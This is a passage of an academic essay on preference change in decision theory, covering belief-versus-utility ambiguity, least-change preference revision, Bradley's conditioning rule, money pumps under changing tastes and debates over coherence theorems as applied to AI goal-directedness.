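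In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) partly agree with Shah, calling expected utility theory "only weakly informative about AI behavior". They recommend studying the mechanisms inside a system, or the economic and evolutionary pressures on it. Such evidence could show whether the system has the kind of utility function an observer attributes to it, or anything like a utility function at all.

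### Belief or weight?

The ambiguity between beliefs and utilities in the umbrella example remains even with a fixed and sensible list of outcomes, and it can affect a whole set of choices at once. Suppose a farmer thinks dry and wet years are equally likely, but gets twice as much utility from any given amount of grain in a dry year. The farmer compares contracts that deliver grain in one kind of year or the other by multiplying probability by utility. Grain therefore gets a weight of 1/2 × 2 = 1 in a dry year and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 in a wet year.

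Suppose a neighbour thinks the chance of a dry year is 2/3 and gets the same utility from grain in any year. The neighbour's factors are 2/3 and 1/3. The ratio is two to one for both farmers, so they make the same choice from any set of contracts. If a farmer who used to treat the two kinds of year alike starts making these choices after a drought, the farmer may now think the chance of a dry year is 2/3 instead of 1/2, or may have come to care twice as much about grain in dry years.

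Bets on the weather would separate the two only if the observer first established that the prize is equally useful in any year. If everything, including money, matters twice as much to the farmer in a drought, the bets have the same ambiguity as the grain.

Watching how the farmers respond to forecasts doesn't help either. Suppose a drought warning is again seven times as likely before a dry year as before a wet one. The warning raises both farmers' ratios from 2:1 to 14:1, and they continue to make identical choices.

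As Strohmaier and Messerli note, Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the utility of an outcome is independent of the state of the world. The theory then assigns both farmers a probability of 2/3 for a dry year, although one of them thinks it is 1/2. It can still predict which contracts they will sign, but it can misdescribe what they believe. Mongin (2018) compares Savage's betting-based notion of probability with the everyday notion of belief, and rejects as too simple the view that decision theory just restates everyday psychology in formal language.

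The ambiguity matters when we judge whether a change was reasonable. If the farmer's belief moved from 1/2 to 2/3, we can ask whether the evidence justified the move. But Bayes's rule has no bearing on whether it was reasonable to start caring twice as much. The farmer's estimate of the chance of drought, or the forecasts they have read, could help show which change happened.

### Limits on how to describe outcomes

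An economist can restrict stable-utility explanations by fixing the list of outcomes before looking at the choices. If only grain and water count, no fixed ranking fits a farmer who, with the same amount of grain, strictly prefers 20 megalitres of water to 30 one year and 30 to 20 the next. But the list may omit something the farmer cares about. Suppose neighbours divide a common supply, and the farmer always takes the second-largest share to avoid looking greedy. Offered 20 or 30 megalitres, the farmer takes 20. Offered 20, 30 or 40, the farmer takes 30. The preference between 20 and 30 has reversed if outcomes are described only in megalitres, but not if taking the largest share counts as part of the outcome.

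The economist Amartya Sen used cases like this to argue against the idea that choices always reflect a fixed ranking of pairs of options. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines how well redescription handles such cases and two well-known paradoxes of choice under risk and uncertainty. The alternative is to leave outcomes as material goods and change the rule for choosing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function. Baccelli and Mongin have called this unworkable for models of regret, and Schwarz accepts that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. Fixing the list of outcomes in advance makes a theory testable, but the theory may fail a test only because the list was too short.

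Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only when it isn't irrational to prefer one to the other, which gives a principled way to draw up the list. The polite farmer could then distinguish taking the largest share of water from taking the same amount when the options are different, because it is sensible to care about manners. Grace's agent probably could not distinguish red balls on Tuesdays from red balls on Wednesdays.

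The drawback is that rationality then requires more than consistency. As Dietrich and List report, Broome regards this as unavoidable, because he has argued that people who follow Hume in demanding only consistency end up with hardly any demands at all. For changes in preference, though, the principle comes close to assuming the answer. To decide whether water before a drought and water after it are different outcomes, we must first decide whether a drought can make it reasonable to value water differently, which is what we wanted to use the theory to decide.

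The economist Ken Binmore's "Aesop principle" requires an agent's preferences, beliefs and judgements of what is feasible to be independent of one another. If an agent obeys it, news cannot alter its tastes, so any change after news must be a change in belief. This would settle the case of the two farmers, but only by assuming there are no cases like that of the outgoing person who lost all taste for company after a bereavement.

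The principle also leaves very few intrinsic preferences. On Bradley's reading, Binmore calls a preference intrinsic only if nothing the agent could learn would change it. Bradley objects that even a desire for wealth or good looks would disappear if we learned that they would make others envious enough to kill us. Binmore could reply that the real preference is for wealth without murderous envy. But each such exception requires a more detailed description of the outcomes, and the principle was supposed to limit redescription.

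Penalizing complexity is more flexible. Suppose an observer records 64 offers of water at various prices and whether a farmer accepted each one. Listing the answers takes 64 bits, one for each yes or no. If the farmer always accepts up to some maximum price, and there are 128 possible maximums, stating the maximum takes only 7 bits. If the maximum changed once, stating both maximums and the date of the change takes 20 bits. A fixed taste combined with a hidden stock of skill might take 28 bits, with 7 each for the taste and the stock's starting level, growth and decay. (These counts leave out the bits needed to state the form of each rule.) If the last two accounts fit equally well, the change in taste receives the smaller penalty, and a utility function that merely lists whatever the farmer does receives the largest penalty of all.

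However, the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a single word for "water after a drought", a preference for it can be described as briefly as any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simple models can't rule out some absurd interpretations of human behaviour. For example, someone who maximises a utility function makes the same choices as someone who minimises its negative, and the two descriptions are almost equally long.

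A preference change can have a short description without having a good reason. Describing one change, on one date, in how much a farmer values something takes 20 bits, whether the farmer came to value water more after a year of drought or dust more overnight.

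## How one changed preference should affect the others

If fundamental preferences do change, one way to judge a change is by how the agent's other preferences change with it. Take a reader who ranks science fiction over crime and crime over fantasy. If this reader comes to prefer fantasy to science fiction and changes no other preference, their preferences form a cycle, so at least one other preference has to change too. Several theories take a single change as given and specify which other preferences should change with it. Strohmaier and Messerli call these "input-assimilation" models, because the agent has to fit one new preference (the input) into an existing set.

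### Least change

Some of these models adapt a theory of belief revision. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson described how someone should revise their beliefs after accepting a claim that contradicts them. In their theory, known as AGM after their initials, the person restores consistency while giving up as little as possible. Sven Ove Hansson applied the same idea to preferences in 1995, and later developed it with Till Grüne-Yanoff.

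Hansson distinguishes four operations. In a revision, the agent gains a preference, and in a contraction, it loses one. In an addition, a new alternative enters the ranking, as when the reader discovers horror, and in a subtraction, an alternative leaves it. A contraction, like a revision, can force other preferences to change. If the reader stops preferring science fiction to fantasy, they must also stop preferring science fiction to crime or crime to fantasy, because those two preferences together imply the one they lost.

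To allow for missing preferences, Hansson represents a state of mind by a set of rankings. The agent holds a preference only if every ranking in the set includes it. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone who knows that they prefer either *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings* to *Death on the Nile*, but can't remember which. Every ranking in this person's set puts at least one of the two novels above *Death on the Nile*, but neither novel is above it in every ranking. The person therefore holds the "one or the other" preference without holding either specific preference.

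Consistency alone rarely settles how to revise a ranking. Suppose the reader who ranks science fiction over crime over fantasy comes to prefer crime to science fiction. Three orderings without ties include the new preference:

| New ordering, best first | Pairs reversed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, science fiction, fantasy | Science fiction and crime | 1 |
| Crime, fantasy, science fiction | Science fiction and crime; science fiction and fantasy | 2 |
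| Fantasy, crime, science fiction | All pairs | 3 |

The rule of least change selects the first ordering, in which crime and science fiction swap places. A common measure of the distance between two rankings counts the preferences that appear in only one of them. Each reversal counts twice, once for the preference lost and once for the preference gained, so the distances are two, four and six, and the first ordering is still the closest. The result changes if the reader comes to think only that crime is at least as good as science fiction. The nearest ranking then puts the two genres level.

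Least change doesn't always determine a single new ranking. Suppose the reader comes to prefer fantasy, their lowest-ranked genre, to science fiction, their highest. They can move science fiction to the bottom or fantasy to the top, and either move reverses two pairs. Hansson deals with such cases using a priority index, which lists the alternatives that the experience has "loosened". Preferences about these alternatives change first. If rereading *The Lord of the Rings* changed the reader's mind, it probably loosened their preferences about fantasy, so they should raise fantasy and keep science fiction over crime. If a run of bad space operas changed their mind, they should drop science fiction and keep crime over fantasy. The index takes precedence over the number of reversals, so the reader should reverse several loosened preferences rather than one that isn't loosened.

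### Ranking the comparisons

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, use a full ranking of the agent's comparisons to decide which ones to keep. They assume that the agent explicitly holds only the comparisons between adjacent items in the original ranking. The reader therefore explicitly prefers science fiction to crime and crime to fantasy, and infers a preference for science fiction over fantasy.

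To accept fantasy over science fiction, the reader starts with that preference and adds any earlier comparisons that are not involved in the conflict, though here there are none. They then go through the remaining neighbouring comparisons in order of importance, adding each one unless it would create a circle. If science fiction over crime is more important to them, they end up ranking fantasy first, then science fiction, then crime. If crime over fantasy is more important, they end up ranking crime first, then fantasy, then science fiction. If the two are equally important, they drop both and keep only the new preference.

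Haret and Wallner's main result is that a method of revising preferences meets four conditions exactly when some ranking of comparisons would produce the same results through this procedure. First, the agent must accept the new preference and build the result only from it and the old neighbouring comparisons, without circles. Second, the agent must keep every comparison that is not involved in the conflict. The last two conditions require that revising by two new preferences at once give the same result as revising by one and then adding the other, whenever that addition creates no circle. Under these conditions, a reader who gives up crime over fantasy to keep science fiction over crime must do so again whenever only those two comparisons compete.

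The last two conditions need a restriction. Suppose the reader ranks science fiction, crime, fantasy and romance in that order, and cares most about keeping science fiction over crime and least about keeping fantasy over romance. If they accept romance over science fiction, they keep the first two comparisons and drop fantasy over romance. If they also accept fantasy over science fiction, they can no longer keep both of the first two, so they drop crime over fantasy. They can then keep fantasy over romance, and their new ranking is fantasy, romance, science fiction, crime. The reader's priorities haven't changed, though an observer might think they had. Haret and Wallner therefore apply these conditions only when the second new preference does not block a combination of old comparisons that the first one allowed.

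The theorem doesn't determine which comparisons should matter more. Haret and Wallner aim only to ensure that the agent chooses coherently between them, so a reader could rank comparisons by the colour of the books' covers and still meet all four conditions.

### Why change as little as possible?

In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) gives three arguments for the principle behind least change. The principle is that an agent is justified in keeping a preference that is consistent with its others until its reasons against the preference are at least as good as its reasons for it.

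There are several reasons to avoid unnecessary changes to preferences. Changing them takes effort, because an agent has to work out what consistency requires and then carry it out, which can be hard when a preference comes from appetite or addiction. Preferences also store the results of past effort, often after people have forgotten why they formed them. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone who spends months on two long biographies before deciding which is better, and shouldn't throw that judgement away without need. Unnecessary changes also make planning difficult, because people make long-term plans and check them against their current preferences. Finally, stable preferences are part of a person's identity.

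These arguments are stronger for some preferences than for others. Someone who picked up a taste by accident loses no past effort by dropping it, and a taste that plays no part in their plans may be easy to drop. The arguments also assume that preferences are mental states, as Strohmaier and Messerli point out. If a preference is only a summary of choices, it is hard to see how an agent could invest effort in it or find it difficult to remove.

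The number of reversals can also be a poor guide to how preferences should be revised. Grüne-Yanoff imagines a diner who ranks an Afghan restaurant first, a Bangladeshi one second and a Chinese one third. The diner then comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar (perhaps both have a Pakistani chef), the diner has a reason to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Bangladeshi one too. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this would justify reversing all three pairs. But the diner could take the similarity into account with only two reversals, by putting the Chinese restaurant first and leaving the other two in order. Still, the example shows that the content of the preferences matters as well as the number reversed. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that Hansson's priority index can't easily express a rule such as "if this preference changes, that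 one must change too".

### Bradley's rule

Rankings of genres leave out how strongly the reader prefers one to another and how likely each outcome is. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives a rule that takes both into account. It builds on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns a probability and a desirability to each proposition, such as "the reservoir will be full in autumn". A proposition's desirability measures how welcome the news that it is true would be. It is the average desirability of the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. A tautology, such as "the reservoir will be full or it won't", is no news, so its desirability is zero by convention.

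Let p and v be the agent's old probabilities and desirabilities, and let q and w be the new ones. Divide the possibilities into cells A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. An experience changes the agent's attitudes to these cells, and the rule, which Bradley calls generalised conditioning, gives the new attitudes to any other proposition X:

q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

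The first equation gives the new probability of X. It multiplies the old probability of X given each cell by that cell's new probability, then adds up the results. The second equation gives the new desirability of X. It adds the change in each cell's desirability to the old desirability of X and that cell together, then averages the results, weighting each by the cell's new probability given X.

For example, suppose a farmer thinks the reservoir is equally likely to be full or low in autumn. The farmer is also equally likely to irrigate sparingly or heavily. The chance of a full reservoir is three in four after sparing irrigation and one in four after heavy irrigation. A full reservoir has a desirability of 2 and a low one has a desirability of −2, so the average is zero.

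The farmer then comes to care about water for its own sake, and the desirability of a full reservoir rises to 6. No probabilities change. The two cells are equally likely and their desirabilities must still average to zero, so the desirability of a low reservoir falls to −6. The change in preference is the growth in the gap between the two cells, from 4 to 12. The fall to −6 isn't a second change in preference, since zero only marks the average.

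| Outcome | Probability | Old desirability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing irrigation, full reservoir | 3/8 | 1 | 5 |
| Heavy irrigation, full reservoir | 1/8 | 5 | 9 |
| Sparing irrigation, low reservoir | 1/8 | −5 | −9 |
| Heavy irrigation, low reservoir | 3/8 | −1 | −5 |

Before the change, the desirability of sparing irrigation was 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5, and that of heavy irrigation was 0.5. Now the desirability of sparing irrigation is 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × (−9) = 1.5, and that of heavy irrigation is −1.5. A farmer who used to irrigate heavily should therefore switch to irrigating sparingly.

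### What has to stay fixed

In each cell, heavy irrigation is better than sparing irrigation by 4, both before and after the change. If the reservoir were certain to be full, the farmer would still want the bigger harvest. Bradley's rule relies on such conditional attitudes staying fixed. When the tautology has desirability zero, the conditional desirability of X given A is v(X and A) − v(A). For sparing irrigation given a full reservoir, this is 1 − 2 = −1 before the change and 5 − 6 = −1 after it.

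Bradley illustrates this with someone who decides to get fit and so becomes keener on a long walk to work. This needn't change how much they would want to phone their mother if they took the walk. Taking the walk and phoning her becomes more desirable, but only because the walk does.

The argument for keeping conditional attitudes fixed is that supposing something to be true already takes account of how it affects everything else, so how likely it is should make no further difference. Similarly, if the farmer has changed only how they feel about the level of the reservoir, they have no reason to feel differently about heavy irrigation in a year when the reservoir is full. If they do, they must have changed in some other way too. Bradley proves that, given a technical assumption, an agent must change its attitudes by this rule if it satisfies Jeffrey's axioms before and after the change and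 keeps its conditional preferences.

Conditional attitudes don't always stay fixed. Someone who learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it may come away with more than that information. New evidence can also reasonably change a conditional belief. If you hear that someone plans to take the bus, you may infer that they know it is reliable, and lower your estimate of how likely they are to be late if they take it. Bradley concludes that, if such counterexamples are genuine, the theorem shows where the rule applies but doesn't justify using it everywhere.

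Grüne-Yanoff notes that, with suitable cells, Bradley's rule can represent any change from one set of probabilities and desirabilities to another. If the four outcomes in the table were the cells, the farmer could give them any new desirabilities with a weighted average of zero, and the second equation would only average them. The rule therefore restricts the farmer only if something other than the final result determines the cells, such as evidence that the drought changed the farmer's attitude to water and nothing else.

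### What counts as a small change

Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's rule has no measure of how similar the new desirabilities are to the old ones. When the reader comes to prefer fantasy to science fiction, the three genres are the cells, and the rule needs their new desirabilities as inputs, so it can't help the reader choose between the possible orderings. Hansson's approach at least rules out the ordering that reverses every pair.

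A defender of Bradley could add a measure of similarity, and Grüne-Yanoff tries two. The first counts how many items need a new desirability. The reader can put fantasy above science fiction by lowering science fiction or raising fantasy, either of which changes one number, while reversing the whole ranking changes two. This agrees with Hansson's count of pairs. The second measure adds up the sizes of the changes. If the genres in first, second and third place always score 3, 2 and 1, the changes add up to 4 for all three new orderings, so they are equally similar to the original by this measure.

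With four items, even the first measure can give a different result from Hansson's. If the reader's favourite genre falls to last place, only one desirability has changed, but three pairs have reversed. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count pairs, because giving up comparisons is what takes the agent effort. That is plausible if the agent stores its preferences as comparisons, but if it stores a degree of desire for each item, lowering a single number might be the smallest change available, however many pairs it reverses.

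An agent could combine the two approaches, using least change to settle the new order of the cells and Bradley's rule to work out what follows for everything else.

 

*Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) connects the two approaches for the case where an agent learns that some event has occurred. It treats some preferences as anchors, which the agent trusts more than the rest and holds fixed when it revises. If the anchors are the agent's old conditional preferences and its preferences between options that give the same outcome whatever happens, only one revision is acceptable, and it matches Bayesian updating. If the agent instead anchors some of its unconditional preferences, it may have to revise its conditional ones, and the result can differ from Bayesian updating. Keeping conditional attitudes fixed is therefore only one way of changing as little as possible.

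The choice of anchor also matters for an agent with no exact probabilities. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails for a fair coin. A second, unrelated coin lies under a cup, and they have no idea how likely it is to show heads. They then learn that the two coins match. A standard method represents their uncertainty by a set of probability functions and updates each one separately. After the update, each function gives the fair coin the same probability of heads that it originally gave the second coin. That could be anything from 0 to 1, so the person is no longer indifferent. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026) shows that this method can remove preferences that a least-change revision could keep. An agent that anchors its original judgement about the fair coin can stay indifferent.

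### A whim carried through consistently

These models can show when an agent has changed one preference without properly adjusting the others. Suppose a farmer hoses down the yard only to get rid of the dust, then wakes up one day loving dust for its own sake but is still just as keen to hose. Under Bradley's rule, hosing should have become less desirable, because it makes a dusty yard less likely. Unless some conditional attitude has also changed, the farmer's preferences are inconsistent.

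But a farmer who sells the hose and takes up dry sweeping satisfies Bradley's rule. So does a reader who comes to prefer crime to science fiction for no reason, as long as they swap the two genres in their ranking and leave fantasy last. The rule is also reversible. If a change from the old attitudes to the new ones satisfies it, so does the change back, provided that no cell's probability has fallen to zero. The farmer could love dust on Monday, hate it on Tuesday and love it again on Wednesday, and each change would satisfy the rule.

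Least change does not protect against whims, because the models assume that the agent must accept the new preference. Haret and Wallner, for instance, assume that it comes from an authoritative source. Rejecting the new preference would be the smallest change of all. It would reverse no pairs, preserve all past effort and upset no plans, so all three of Grüne-Yanoff's arguments support it. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, deciding whether a preference should change at all requires a theory of the sources of change. Without one, the reader's other preferences are revised to fit a whim just as they would be to fit a judgement reached after months of reading.

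## Whether changing preferences can be exploited

A farmer who loves dust on Monday, hates it on Tuesday and loves it again on Wednesday can satisfy every rule of orderly revision. But a trader could make money every week by selling the farmer dust on Monday and charging to take it away on Tuesday. Decision theorists use losses like this to argue that preferences held at one moment must be coherent. It is less clear that such losses count against changing preferences.

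### The ordinary money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from the 1950s about a dean who has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each brings more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the full professorship again and is $60 poorer.

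A candidate who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this by backward induction, which means predicting their last choice first and working back. They would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead back to the full professorship. They prefer the assistant post to the full professorship, so they would stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a job they like better.

The dean can still exploit this candidate by asking for money at the start. Suppose the candidate can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If they refuse, the dean will offer the associate post for free, and if they refuse that, the assistant post. The candidate knows they would take the assistant post over the full professorship, so if they didn't pay, they would accept the associate post to avoid ending up with the assistant post. They prefer the full professorship to the associate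 post, even with $20 less, so they pay, although they could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson blames the three preferences, which the candidate holds all along. Having to give one up to escape confirms that the set was faulty. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising preferences, but assumes that nobody does so during the trades. The argument therefore does not apply directly to an agent whose preferences change.

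### A pump that relies on change

Suppose a farmer holds a voucher for water to be delivered in September. On Monday the farmer prefers grain, and pays a trader $1 to swap the water voucher for a grain voucher. On Tuesday the farmer prefers water, and pays $1 to swap back. The farmer now has the original voucher and $2 less. The farmer's preferences were coherent on each day, and on both days the farmer would have preferred having the water voucher and the $2 to having the voucher alone.

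A neighbour who hires machines by the day has always wanted a tractor on Mondays and a pump on Tuesdays. The neighbour starts with a pump, pays $1 on Monday to swap it for a tractor, and pays $1 on Tuesday to swap back. If having the right machine is worth $3 a day, the neighbour gets $6 of benefit for $2, a net benefit of $4. Keeping the pump on both days would have been worth only $3, so the neighbour gains $1 by making the same trades as the farmer.

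Unlike the neighbour, who uses the tractor on Monday, the farmer gets nothing from holding a grain voucher overnight. Describing the outcomes in more detail could make the farmer's loss disappear, but it could do the same for any loss from a change of preference.

### Three ways to plan for a change

Suppose the farmer knows on Monday what the trader will offer, and also knows that their own preference will reverse overnight. A grain voucher is worth $3 more to the farmer than a water voucher on Monday and will be worth $3 less on Tuesday. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, define three ways to choose in this situation.

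A naive agent picks the plan it now likes best without considering whether it will follow through. The naive farmer loses $2 by buying the grain voucher on Monday, intending to keep it, and then swapping it back on Tuesday.

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. The economist Robert Strotz, who proposed this in the 1950s, called it consistent planning, because the agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. The sophisticated farmer sees that buying grain on Monday would lead to a water voucher and $2 less, so they keep the water voucher. They lose no money, but they give up the result they most wanted on Monday, a grain voucher for $1. They would pay up to $2 more for a contract that prevented them from swapping back. (The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have built a willingness to pay for fewer options into a set of axioms.)

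A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if its preferences change. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach. The resolute farmer buys the grain voucher on Monday and keeps it on Tuesday. This avoids the sure loss, but the farmer has to refuse a swap that they now want to make.

The sophisticated farmer is safe from this trader, but not from one who asks for money upfront. Suppose the farmer starts with a grain voucher, and the trader plans to offer a water voucher on Tuesday in exchange for the grain voucher and $1. On Monday, the trader offers to stay away on Tuesday in return for $1. The farmer hates the idea of the swap on Monday but knows they would accept it on Tuesday, so they pay. They have spent $1 to keep a voucher they could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

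| Approach | Two swaps, starting with water | Fee to stay away, starting with grain |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Water, $2 less | Water, $1 less |
| Sophisticated | Water | Grain, $1 less |
| Resolute | Grain, $1 less | Grain |

The naive farmer suffers a sure loss in the first case, and the sophisticated farmer suffers one in the second. In the second case, the naive farmer pays $1 for a voucher that they do want by then.

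In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond discussed changing tastes using the example of a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and stop, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have tried it, though, they will prefer to continue. A naive person tries it and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one never starts. But if only one dose were available, so that addiction was impossible, the sophisticated person would try it. Removing an option they did not choose changes what they do, and no fixed ranking of the three outcomes would lead to both choices. The sophisticated farmer does the same, keeping the water voucher when they could swap back on Tuesday and buying grain when they couldn't. Hammond looked for the conditions under which changing tastes don't cause this problem, and they are broadly the ones under which naive and sophisticated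 agents choose alike.

### Objections to resoluteness

In the table, only the resolute farmer avoids a sure loss in both cases. McClennen's argument for resoluteness works best in the second case, because on both days the farmer would rather have a grain voucher than the same voucher with $1 less. Gustafsson objects that this reason no longer applies by Tuesday, because the alternative to keeping the grain voucher is then a water voucher for $1, which the farmer prefers. If the farmer's preferences already take account of everything the farmer cares about, it would be irrational to act against them.

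A defender could say that adopting the plan changes what the farmer wants on Tuesday, or makes it impossible for them to swap. But then, as Gustafsson points out, the farmer had the extra option on Monday of setting their future preferences or preventing themselves from swapping. The original problem did not include that option, and a trader could make it expensive.

The farmer could instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the reasons for the plan no longer apply and any money already lost is a sunk cost. This conclusion seems hasty, because many people want to be able to rely on themselves.

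Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the main requirements of decision theory, such as having transitive preferences and choosing what one most prefers, bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. A money pump is usually bad for an agent because it frustrates a more basic desire, such as the desire for money. But the agent could avoid it in several ways, such as by declining to act on a preference at a crucial moment. A desire for stability rules out such temporary fixes. On this view, the farmer has a reason not to waste $2, but has a reason to keep the same taste in vouchers only if they want to be stable in this way.

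Thoma later suggested another way to avoid pumps, in a reply to the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou. Andreou holds that cyclic preferences can be rational, but that rational agents must sometimes act against them to avoid a bad result. Andreou identifies bad results using judgements such as "good" and "terrible" as well as preferences. Thoma (2024) argues that preferences alone may be enough, if the agent applies a suitable rule to a whole series of choices. The rule excludes option A if another available option, B, is preferred to A and to everything that A is preferred to. For the candidate in the dean's office, this excludes the full professorship with $60 less, because the full professorship at no cost is preferred to it and compares at least as well with the other posts.

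Thoma discusses fixed preferences, but the rule also helps in the farmer's case. On both days, the farmer prefers keeping the water voucher to having it with $2 less, so the rule excludes the sure loss. It does not settle whether the farmer should keep the water voucher or buy the grain voucher and stick with it, because buying grain is better by Monday's preferences and keeping the water is better by Tuesday's.

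### Monopolists and markets

Whether an agent loses money also depends on whom it trades with. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes someone with food for three days. On the first day, they give the second and third days each half the weight of the first. On the second day, they will give the third day half the weight of the second, but they do not expect this change.

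This person starts with 3, 2 and 1 units of food for the three days. A trader with no competitors offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, which the person considers just as good. On the second day, the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, which the person again finds just acceptable. They end up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less food on every day than they started with. If they had predicted the change in their preferences, they would have ended with the original 3, 2 and 1.

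Competition between traders also protects the person. If food for any day costs the same, they first trade for 3, 1.5 and 1.5 over the three days, and then for 3, 2 and 1. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive markets no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, if each day contributes separately to their utility. Selden and Wei show that, for utility functions like the one in this example, the person even spends money as if their tastes were fixed. Here, they end up consuming the same amounts as someone who always gave the three days weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

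But an agent can avoid exploitation and still do badly. Laibson considers a person with the same tastes who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and foresees the change. Trading at equal prices, they also end up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six units, so nobody has taken any food from them. Yet they are worse off according to the preferences they have on each of the three days. On the first day they would have liked to save more for the third, but they knew that on the second day they would eat part of whatever they saved.

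Foresight can even lead someone to destroy wealth. Selden and Wei adapt a case from Laibson and Yariv in which a person cares, on the first day, only about consumption on the third. On the second day, they will spend any extra wealth immediately, and the more they consume then, the less they will want to keep for later. With suitable prices, throwing away one of their three units of wealth would raise their consumption on the third day from 1.75 to 2. This can happen even in a competitive market, because on the second day the value they place on one day's consumption depends on how much they consume on another.

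### One person or two?

The farmer lost $2 for nothing, could see the loss coming, and learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday that made the trades worthwhile. This may suggest that the farmer broke a rule of rationality. Any such rule would have to apply across time, because the farmer satisfied every requirement on each day.

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen raised a problem for a similar argument about beliefs. A bookmaker can exploit someone whose beliefs will change predictably by betting with them before and after the change. But the bookmaker can also exploit a married couple who disagree, by making one bet with each of them. The couple are certain to lose money between them, though neither is irrational just because they disagree.

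The point also applies to preferences. Suppose two sisters share a voucher and a bank account, and one deals with the trader on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. The first prefers grain and the second prefers water, so they lose $2 just as the farmer did. They should talk to each other before trading, but neither has to adopt the other's preferences.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that the two cases are alike. Lenman explains in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden holds that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time, and that an agent should treat its beliefs about its own past and future attitudes the same way as its beliefs about other people's attitudes. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss defends a related view, that no norms of rationality are essentially about how attitudes at different times fit together. Both are called time-slice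 views. According to Ryan Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, these views are wrong only if there is a requirement that someone could violate without violating any requirement that applies at a single time.

Hedden compares money pumps with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If two rational people can end up with a result they both like less, so can one person choosing on different days. Gustafsson replies that the players face a dilemma only because they want different things. The candidate in the dean's office has the same preferences at every stage, so their earlier and later choices should be easy to coordinate. This is a good defence of the ordinary money pump, but it doesn't apply to the farmer, who wants different things on Monday and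 Tuesday.

A standard of coherence can also apply to a group. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, call players jointly coherent if they do not let an outsider use them collectively as a money pump. They show that a combination of strategies meets this standard exactly when it can occur in a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody gains by ignoring a shared signal about what to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. Jointly coherent players can therefore end up worse off than they could have been, and they don't need to want the same things to be jointly coherent.

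There are reasons to accept some norms that apply across time. Podgorski (2016) defends them against Hedden by pointing out that we judge processes such as reasoning, which take time, as rational or irrational. Hedden has replied that any such norms may derive from more basic ones that apply at a single time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a norm to complete partial plans, so that someone who has decided to visit Rome must at some point work out how to get there. However, these norms don't forbid the farmer's change, since a person could reason carefully and complete all their plans while coming to prefer water to grain.

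In *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*, Wlodek Rabinowicz takes a position between the two sides. A competent agent can be exploited only if it makes its decisions one by one instead of all together. But making them together can be burdensome, especially when they are spread over time. Rabinowicz therefore thinks money-pump and Dutch-book arguments show only that an agent should satisfy the constraints if it wants to be able to make decisions separately. Isaac Levi, by contrast, accepts such arguments unconditionally when they concern a single time and rejects them completely when they concern different times.

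Rabinowicz's view fits the farmer well. The farmer could decide on Monday what to do on both days, if they had a way to commit to that decision. If they would rather decide each day, stable preferences about vouchers would save them money. The farmer can weigh this practical advantage against the reasons for changing their preferences.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Shah criticised the argument that advanced AI systems will avoid needless losses and so pursue goals consistently. Writers who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

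In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility to four axioms, but it has nothing to do with exploitation. Some results about betting do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

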